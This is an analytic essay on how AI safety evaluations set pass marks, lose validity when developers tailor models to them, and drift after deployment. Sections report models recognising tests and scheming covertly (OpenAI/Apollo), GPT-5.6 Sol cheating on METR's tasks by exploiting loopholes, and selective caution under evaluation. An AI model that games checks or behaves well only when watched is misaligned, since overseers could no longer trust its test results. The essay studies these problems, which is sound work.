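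Educational testers also have to justify pass marks that no data can prove right. In 1994 Michael Kane, who devised the method Shepard describes for listing the assumptions behind a decision, distinguished the performance standard from the passing score. The standard is the level of performance that is good enough for the purpose, and the passing score is the point on the scale meant to correspond to it. Kane proposed defending a passing score with procedural, internal and external evidence.

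Suppose five experts set the pass mark for the refusal test using a common method named after the psychologist William Angoff. Each expert imagines a model that is just safe enough to release and estimates how many of the 1,000 requests it would comply with. They answer 15, 20, 30, 40 and 45. The average is 30, so the pass mark is a compliance rate of 3%.

For procedural evidence, a reviewer would ask how the developer chose the experts, whether the experts understood what "only just safe enough" meant, and whether they trusted the result. For internal evidence, the reviewer would check how consistent the estimates were. The standard error of the five estimates is about 5.7 requests, so another panel might easily have set the mark at 2.4% or 3.6%. For external evidence, the reviewer would check the pass mark against evidence from outside the panel, such as whether red teams find models below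 3% much harder to misuse than models above it.

This is the nearest established use of "procedural" in the dispute about safety evaluations, but it is narrower than the procedural view because it covers only part of the case for a pass mark. The cut scores on the German science test, for example, had mostly good procedural evidence but did badly on the external comparison.

One procedural safeguard is to set the pass mark before seeing the score. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says that testers should agree on capability thresholds when they design an evaluation, instead of debating them while it is under way. If a developer sets the mark at 3% after its model has scored 2.9%, it will find it hard to show that it based the mark on harm.

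### Estimating the cost of a wrong release

AI companies rarely state anything like R. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says companies usually express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which stand in for the likelihood and severity of harm. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as at least thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that OpenAI doesn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition.

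Capability thresholds have a practical advantage, since testers can observe whether a model breaks into a computer but not the probability of a disaster. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds for evaluations. Someone still has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to matter. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) say in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies have made this decision ad hoc and with little justification.

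Anterola and colleagues propose estimating expected harm for each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. The AI system's contribution is the difference between the totals with and without it. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, each success does $1 million of damage, and a model raises the success rate from 1% to 1.5%, expected harm rises from $100 million to $150 million. The method then scales the extra $50 million by how widely the developer makes the model available. If restricting access to vetted customers cut this extra harm to a tenth, it would be $5 million. The same capability could therefore justify different decisions for a public release and a restricted one.

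The inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimate the annual global cost of cybercrime at $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. If a model would raise cybercrime by 1%, the extra harm would be $5 billion using the $500 billion estimate and $166 million using the FBI figure. If wrongly blocking the model would cost $50 million, the formula gives a limit on p of about 1% in the first case and 23% in the second. They call their parameter values illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to propose any number.

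### "Ruled in" and "cannot rule out"

A capability threshold also needs a standard of proof. Suppose experts think a model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability. A company that adds safeguards only once it has ruled the capability in, say at 90%, won't add them, but one that adds them unless it has ruled the capability out, say below 5%, will. By the same formula, waiting for 90% makes sense only if needless safeguards are nine times as bad as missing ones, while acting at 5% makes sense if missing safeguards are 19 times as bad as needless ones.

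OpenAI used both standards for its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It tightened security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements.

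OpenAI then gathered more evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer. OpenAI now concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

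The change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" reflected much stronger evidence, but OpenAI had already acted on the weaker finding. Doing so is consistent with the formula when a mistake could be disastrous and a pause of a few weeks does comparatively little harm. The wording may also have affected when OpenAI's duty to halt development began. The 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. If that duty begins when a company can't rule the level out, it began by 7 August, when OpenAI announced only a partial pause. If it begins when the company is convinced that the model meets the level, it began around 1 September, by which time OpenAI considered its safeguards adequate.

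OpenAI also acknowledged the burden of false alarms. It expected Astra's safeguards to disrupt users' work more at launch than it ultimately intended, including the work of people who defend computer systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards could interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity, and flagged tasks would stop altogether for customers using the model through OpenAI's API.

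If Anthropic had built Astra, the same finding might have had no set consequence. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped cyber capabilities from its thresholds in February 2026, although it still tests for them.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rarer expertise. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, describes the model as broadly as capable as earlier ones that the company had "conservatively treated" as reaching CB-1 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic therefore treats Opus 5.5 the same way and uses filters that block dangerous help in real time. In the entry for another model, Claude Fable 5.1, the company admits that it can't easily say with full confidence whether any model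 has reached CB-1. Anthropic had already applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a similar risk (*System card*, 2025).

The phrase "treated as" is useful because it lets Anthropic act as if Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 without claiming to know that it has. The consequences of being wrong can justify the action without changing the test results.

The CB-2 threshold alone doesn't determine which safeguards Anthropic applies. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached the threshold. Expert red teamers found that the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature, and made errors that non-specialists missed. Anthropic still applied expanded safeguards that restrict access to biological research that could be used for good or harm. It also judged the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 to be below the threshold but didn't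 apply these safeguards to it, which suggests that Anthropic saw too little risk from that model to justify the loss to legitimate researchers.

The CB-2 judgement depends heavily on people. An outside review by MCNAIR drew attention to the role of labour-intensive human evaluations in the same judgement about the earlier Mythos 5.1. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic used to describe CB-2 in terms of help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, but that a model now meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a moderately resourced team without being able to replace a leading specialist would seem to meet only the old description.

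Anthropic's reference point for automated AI research is a score of 85% on a test built from engineering problems that its staff had solved. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score that much. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. Sampling error is unlikely to matter when the gap is nearly 30 points, but it is still an open question whether 85% is the right mark.

### Pass marks in European law

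Article 51 of the EU's AI Act places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators can assess using indicators and benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* still gives this figure in October 2026. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have exceeded the EU threshold but not the US one. We can't tell which threshold was better from the number of operations.

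The presumption resembles "cannot rule out". A developer whose model is above the line must notify the European Commission and may argue that the model is an exception. Below the line, the Commission must justify designating a model. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data and number of users, along with benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities. The annex sets no pass mark for any benchmark, so the Commission would have to decide what score counts as too high.

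Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the systemic-risk classification may become meaningless, and give a false sense of security, if the benchmarks don't capture the risk that models pose. Classifying a harmless model as a systemic risk burdens its developer with needless duties, and failing to classify a dangerous one lets its developer avoid duties it should have. Regulators have to weigh both consequences when they choose a pass mark, but doing so won't show whether the benchmark measures risk.

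### Expected costs and observed effects

Rudner's argument makes it hard to defend a procedure that ignores the costs of error. A developer that claims to have set its 3% mark on technical grounds alone has probably made an unstated assumption about B and R. Considering these costs doesn't commit anyone to the consequential view, because people expect them before they decide. Cizek could count them as part of the case for using a score and treat the score's meaning as a separate question.

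Douglas later argued that values may properly affect how much evidence people demand before they accept a claim, but may not replace that evidence. For example, the prospect of a deadly attack is a good reason to demand more tests before calling a model safe, but it isn't evidence that the model complied with more than 20 requests.

Outcomes after release can still be evidence about the score. Suppose a developer with a limit of 10% releases 100 models, each with an estimated 5% chance of being unsafe. If five prove unsafe, the harm may be terrible, but the estimates were good. If 30 prove unsafe, the estimates were almost certainly too low, and the developer should look for a flaw in its tests. Suppose instead that only five prove unsafe, but each does so much damage that R is 20 times B, not 9 times. The limit should have been 4.8%, so the developer should have blocked all 100 models even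 though its estimate of 5% was accurate.

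## How developers and models adapt to the tests

If a developer releases only models with a compliance rate below 3%, its engineers have a reason to get the rate under that limit. They may do this by making the model harder to misuse or by making it better at this test. Both lower the rate, so nobody can tell from the rate alone which of the two happened.

### How a score loses its meaning

Suppose the refusal test begins as a research tool. Nobody trains models to pass it, and models with low compliance rates resist red teams better. A regulator notices this, and both the regulator and large customers start asking developers for their compliance rates. Developers now run the test every week during training and keep the changes that lower the rate. Some of these changes teach models to recognise harmful purposes. Others teach them to refuse short English messages that contain alarming words,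 because most of the test's 1,000 requests look like that. A year later, most companies report rates below 1%, but red teams get past the safeguards about as easily as before. The requests and the judge haven't changed, and nobody has deliberately cheated.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law is similar but broader. The psychologist Donald Campbell thought that the more people rely on a social statistic for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. In the refusal example, both laws cover the weaker link between the score and resistance to misuse, but only Campbell's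 law covers the nurses who can no longer get an answer about drug doses.

Campbell applied his law to school tests. When a test has high stakes, teachers may spend more time on the topics it covers and drill pupils in its format, which is known as teaching to the test. Daniel Koretz, Lorrie Shepard and two colleagues reported a clear case in 1991. After an American school district switched to a different mathematics test, its scores dropped, then recovered over the next few years. When the researchers gave the old test again, pupils did much worse than earlier pupils had when it still counted, so the recovery had been largely specific to the new test.

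*EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), uses four categories from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to describe how a score can become misleading. A regressional failure happens because the model with the best score was probably also lucky. An extremal failure happens when the relationship between a score and what it is meant to measure breaks down at extreme scores, as when a model gets its compliance rate to 0% by refusing everything. In a causal failure, developers change something that tended to accompany safety but didn't cause it, such as a polite tone in refusals. In an adversarial failure, someone games the test on purpose. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that developers can't tell from a suspicious score alone which of these has happened. They need to know because repeating the test could expose luck but wouldn't show that a polite tone is irrelevant to safety.

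### A simple model of safety and test-specific gain

Let T be a model's true safety and G the part of its score that comes from suiting this particular test. Its score is then S = T + G, with higher scores meaning safer. If T and G are independent, the correlation between score and safety across models is

corr(S, T) = √[Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(G))]

Suppose a model's test score is the sum of its true safety and a gain unrelated to safety. Across models, true safety has a variance of 1, and before anyone tailors a model to the test, the gain has a variance of 0.25. The correlation between score and true safety is then √(1 / 1.25) = 0.89. Now suppose some developers tailor their models heavily while others hardly do, and the variance of the gain rises to 4. The correlation falls to √(1 / 5) = 0.45, although no model has become less safe.

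The change matters a great deal to a customer comparing models. If T and G are normally distributed, a model that scores 2 points above average before the tailoring can be expected to be 1.6 points safer than average. After the tailoring, a model with the same score can be expected to be only 0.4 points safer.

In the model, tailoring is unrelated to true safety and does not change it. The model also leaves out changes in how users and attackers behave after release. Other assumptions give different results.

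| What developers do | Var(T) | Var(G) | Correlation between T and G | Correlation between score and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any tailoring | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Tailoring unrelated to safety | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Developers of safer models tailor more | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Developers of less safe models tailor more | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Every developer adds the same gain | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.89 |
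| Training for the test also widens differences in true safety | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.89 |

The fourth row is the most worrying. It's also quite plausible, because a company with weak safeguards may have the most to gain from tailoring. A customer then couldn't tell from the score which model is safer.

In the fifth row, the ranking stays the same, but a pass mark can become unreliable. If tailoring lowers every compliance rate by three percentage points, a model that would have failed with 5% passes with 2%. Scores may also become too close to rank the models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the leading models' scores were bunched together.

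### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Developers can raise some safety scores without working on safety or tailoring models to the tests, because the scores improve as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this was. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the weighted combination of test results that varied most between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

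| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −0.31 |
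| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, score better on one of these benchmarks and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

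How researchers score a property can matter more than which property they choose. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on exam questions. Another, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, correlated at only 0.20.

A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A more capable model may give less false medical advice, which is a safety benefit even if developers made no special effort to achieve it. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have one. Ren and colleagues didn't test whether any of the benchmarks predict harm, so their study is best read as evidence that safety scores can rise without work on safety.

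Later studies support this but complicate it. Desai and colleagues compared 53 models and found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The findings held when they separately analysed models released before and after October 2024, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to older models.

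A developer that raises a model's refusal scores by making it stricter may not have made it more truthful. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and used the 134 with complete results to look for underlying traits. A single trait explained only 47% of the variation, while three traits, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. The paper also found the trade-off with over-refusal that Desai and colleagues reported, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

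Some scoring rules make it possible to do fairly well with no judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks models whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives it

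F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. Averaging accuracy on the two kinds of record would give the program a score of only 0.5, the same as guessing.

Wang and colleagues also warned that such patterns can disappear when more models are tested. Among the first seven models they tested, those better at recognising safe records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

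### Publishing the best of several scores

A company can also raise its score by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the result, but they also ran experiments that others could repeat.

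In one experiment, researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but a company that is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from it anyway. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

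The same practice could let a model that should fail meet the 3% pass mark. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each with a true compliance rate of 4% on requests like those in the test. Each version has about a 4% chance of passing by complying with fewer than 30 of 1,000 requests. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 27 passes is 1 − 0.96^27, or about 67%. Keeping the requests secret wouldn't help, because the developer chooses a version after seeing the scores. Testing the chosen version again on new requests would help a lot, because its chance of passing would again be about 4%.

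Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data. On questions from the Arena, the version trained with none beat a rival in 23.5% of comparisons, the version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. The researchers took this as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. However, MMLU measures exam knowledge, so the model might still have become better at giving people answers they like. A stronger check would be a different test of the same ability, as in the school district study.

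### Simulating developers, users and regulators together

A company's decision to tailor its model to a benchmark depends on how its rivals, customers and investors respond to the scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates these relationships with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of users. Each developer's model has six abilities, one of which is safety. Benchmark scores and user satisfaction are both weighted sums of these abilities, and the weights for satisfaction reflect what users need. Over 40 monthly rounds, developers guess from their scores which abilities each benchmark rewards and invest in them. High scores attract users and funders, which gives developers another reason to invest in the same abilities.

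One study compared public and private benchmarks. It measured the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs the benchmark matches best. When language models played the developers, funders and regulator, making every benchmark private narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. On those three, the gap widened in all ten runs. One of them was a test of clinical reasoning. Its public version mainly rewarded medical knowledge, while its private version gave more credit for general reasoning. Developers had invested heavily in general reasoning, so scores rose although users were no better served.

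This result depends on the simulation's assumption that private tests weight the abilities differently from public ones. When the researchers kept the weights the same, the gap did not widen consistently for any benchmark. In runs where developers followed fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change came from the different weights, and hardly any came from developers investing differently. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether secrecy discourages tailoring, but it does show that replacing a public test with a secret one risks changing what is measured. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to check against real leaderboards. User satisfaction is also a poor substitute for safety, because the satisfied users may include criminals.

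### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This became a problem in a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. They trained two models to reason about written rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for its model o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

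But Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) says that models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates these results. Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that the researchers also showed that awareness itself makes covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may be good behaviour that appears only in tests.

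A rough calculation shows how much covert action a model's awareness of being tested could hide. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test and does so at a rate r when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of the tests, regardless of their content, the measured rate is (1 − a)r. With r at 10%, the measured rate would be 9.8% if the model recognised 2% of tests and 7.9% if it recognised 20.6%. With r at 13%, the model would have to recognise about 97% of tests for the measured rate to be 0.4%.

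On these assumptions, awareness at the level seen in the experimental run couldn't explain most of the improvement. But the 20.6% may not apply to the two models that received the new training. Researchers detect awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without writing that down. It might also be best at recognising the situations in which it would otherwise scheme, so a small amount of awareness could hide a lot of scheming. The training probably reduced scheming, but the test results alone can't show by how much.

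Evaluators now measure awareness in its own right. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists it among the properties Apollo assessed in Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026. In July, Apollo reported no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Such a comparison can be sound even if all the models behave better in tests than elsewhere, as long as they do so to a similar degree. The ranking would then be right but the measured rates would all be too low, as in the case where every developer adds the same gain.

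### When a model cheats

Developers often train models by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, so a model may learn to satisfy the checks without doing the task. This behaviour prevented METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, from getting a clear result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

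METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. R&D World gives the results under this rule and two others.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
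| As success | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. Discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more. METR still thought Sol was not far above the best existing models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

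How to score cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure. An employer who wants to know whether Sol can do honest work should treat cheating as failure. In a dangerous-capability test, that rule could understate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting every shortcut as success can overstate it, because exploiting a flaw in a test's scoring doesn't show that a model could break into a bank.

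Suppose a company adds safeguards to any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol would not get them under METR's usual rule but would under the other two. If the company instead adds safeguards unless it can rule out a horizon above 40 hours, the wide interval around 71 hours would be enough to require them. The cheating also matters for safety, since a company may not want to give important work to an agent that often breaks the rules.

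### Whether better tests are enough

A defender of the procedural view can treat all of this as measurement error and propose repairs. Testers can replace leaked requests, close loopholes and keep new requests secret. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every score and limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Testers can also look for odd patterns in a model's answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, in some cases only on certain kinds of request. A statistical check caught at least 80% of the cases of selective caution but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. When a model was more cautious about everything, testers needed its earlier results to notice the change. A model that has learned to behave this way without being told might be harder to catch.

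These repairs are worthwhile, but they become less effective over time. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions in a December 2024 sample from Chatbot Arena appeared again word for word in January, even though visitors write their own questions, which should make the test hard to prepare for. Testing with new requests also can't detect tailoring to features that they share with the old ones, such as alarming words.

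A defender of the consequential view would say that these errors come from using the test, so nobody can find them by examining the test alone. Two countries, each with its own developers, might use identical requests and judges. In one, researchers publish the compliance rates and nobody acts on them. In the other, a regulator blocks every model above 3%. After a few years, a rate of 2% may be good evidence of resistance to misuse in the first country but poor evidence in the second. An inspector would find no difference in the requests, the judge or the statistics. She would have to ask how developers had trained their models, how many versions they had tried and whether their scores on other tests had also improved.

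This is a good argument against validating a test once, before anyone uses it, and relying on it indefinitely, but it doesn't show that every effect of a test bears on its validity. To interpret the 2%, the inspector needs to know whether developers tailored their models, but not whether the regulator's rule did more good than harm. Cizek could therefore keep his two questions separate, but he would have to accept that evidence about a score's meaning goes out of date, and that someone must keep collecting it for as long as people act on the score.

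Pressure to do well on a test can also make models safer, just as an essay exam can lead teachers to teach pupils to write good essays. Suppose a developer never sees the test's 1,000 requests but trains its model on its own varied examples of the same harms. The compliance rate falls from 6% to 2% on the test and from 7% to 3% on requests by other authors. Red teams take three times as long to get past the safeguards, and the model still answers nurses' questions. The developer has made the model safer, partly because of the test. If the rate on the other authors' requests had stayed at 7%, the improvement on the test would probably have been mostly specific to that test.

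## How deployment changes the risk being measured

A score can go out of date even if nobody has tailored a model to the test. Releasing a model changes who uses it and what they ask. It can also change the text that later models learn from and prompt rivals to release their own models, which changes what other tools people have. An unchanged benchmark may then reflect conditions that ended soon after the release.

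### When attackers find the weak spot

Suppose that 50 of the developer's 1,000 requests are split requests, which break a harmful task into several innocent-looking steps. The model complies with 20% of these and 1% of the rest, so its expected compliance rate is

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0195, or about 2%

Suppose also that 5% of the harmful requests people send at first are split, so the test has the right mix and the 2% is accurate. Then somebody explains the trick on a forum, and soon half of all harmful requests are split. The compliance rate in use becomes

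0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.105, or 10.5%

The model hasn't changed, and if the developer repeated the test, it would get about 2% again. The true rate passed 3% when split requests reached about 10.5% of the total, roughly double their original share. The number of successful attacks may grow even faster. If attackers send 100,000 harmful requests in the first month and 400,000 a month once word has spread, successes rise from 1,950 to 42,000 a month.

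This is an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but each kind of case still leads to the same results. In concept shift, the same kind of case leads to different results. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, illustrate the difference with hospitals. A system for prioritising patients may alter which patients arrive and when, without altering what their symptoms mean. But if a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, and staff prevent it with extra care, the link between the patient's characteristics and readmission changes. In the refusal example, concept shift would occur if attackers found a better way to split requests and the 20% rose to 40%.

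A developer can correct for covariate shift with arithmetic only if it reported the 20% and the 1% separately, not just the overall 2%, and knows the new share of split requests. Concept shift requires new tests however the results were reported.

### When other models raise the baseline

Marginal uplift can change even if people use a model in the same way as before. Suppose attackers succeed in 12% of attempts with a model and 4% without it, so the uplift is 8 percentage points. Then another developer releases a comparable model for free, and attackers without the first model succeed in 11% of attempts. The first model's uplift is now 1 point, but attackers who use it still succeed 12% of the time, and the others succeed nearly three times as often as before.

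The 1-point figure measures what the developer would achieve by withdrawing its model today, not how much danger the two models have created together. If attackers always use the better model available, withdrawing the first would lower their success rate from 12% to 11%, and withdrawing the rival's would not lower it at all. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds little, although the two together added 8 points. The same thing can happen gradually. If four successive models each raise the success rate by 2 points, all four would pass a limit of 3 points of uplift over the previous model, despite adding 8 points in total.

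A small uplift is also harder to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random to find out whether they change outcomes, and derive how many cases this takes. Their formula compares two proportions, so it can also be applied to an uplift study. For success rates a and b and the usual 5% significance level, the minimum size of each group is

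N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

To detect a difference between 12% and 4% about half the time, a study needs about 88 people per group. For a difference between 12% and 11%, it needs about 7,800. Once strong models are freely available, a study with 100 people per group will probably find no significant uplift, and readers could mistake that for evidence that the model is harmless.

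Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a rival's release can't reduce the measured uplift. But *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the policy, says that OpenAI may adjust its safeguard requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

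Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The conditions are real constraints, but how strict they are depends on what counts as a meaningful increase. In the example, removing every safeguard might add only 1 point to what attackers can already do. Staying more protective than a rival is also a low standard if the rival is careless.

It is unclear how long the clause will last. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI has recently been tightening its requirements. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that new demands for evidence were slowing releases and that the company had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

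### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it thinks may default, and the higher payments make default more likely. Goodhart's law covers some such cases, but a prediction can be performative without anyone gaming a measure. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes navigation software that recommends the fastest road, which then fills up with drivers following the recommendation.

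Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that people encounter once they use that model. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on a case Z, its performative risk is its average loss on the cases it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

In the refusal example, Z is a harmful request, and each compliance again counts as a loss of 1. The performative risk is the average loss that the developer would find after release, 10.5%. The test measured the average loss on the old mix of requests, which was about 2%.

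Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals a developer might have. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data changes nothing. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each model judged on the data it produces. They use biased coins to show that the two can differ. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point on the forecast adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of heads. A second coin favours tails in the same way, and the forecaster wants the lowest average squared error.

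| Forecaster | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effect of forecasts | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

If the first forecaster keeps retraining on the latest results, the forecast goes from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%. This stable forecast is accurate. The optimal forecast is too high by nearly 7 points, but it has the lowest error because it makes the coin more predictable. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an optimal model is also harder to recognise, because it has to be compared with every possible alternative, while a stable model can be confirmed by retraining it on its own data.

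Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β is a maximum for how fast the loss's slope changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. The theorem also requires the curvature to be positive and the slope to change smoothly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

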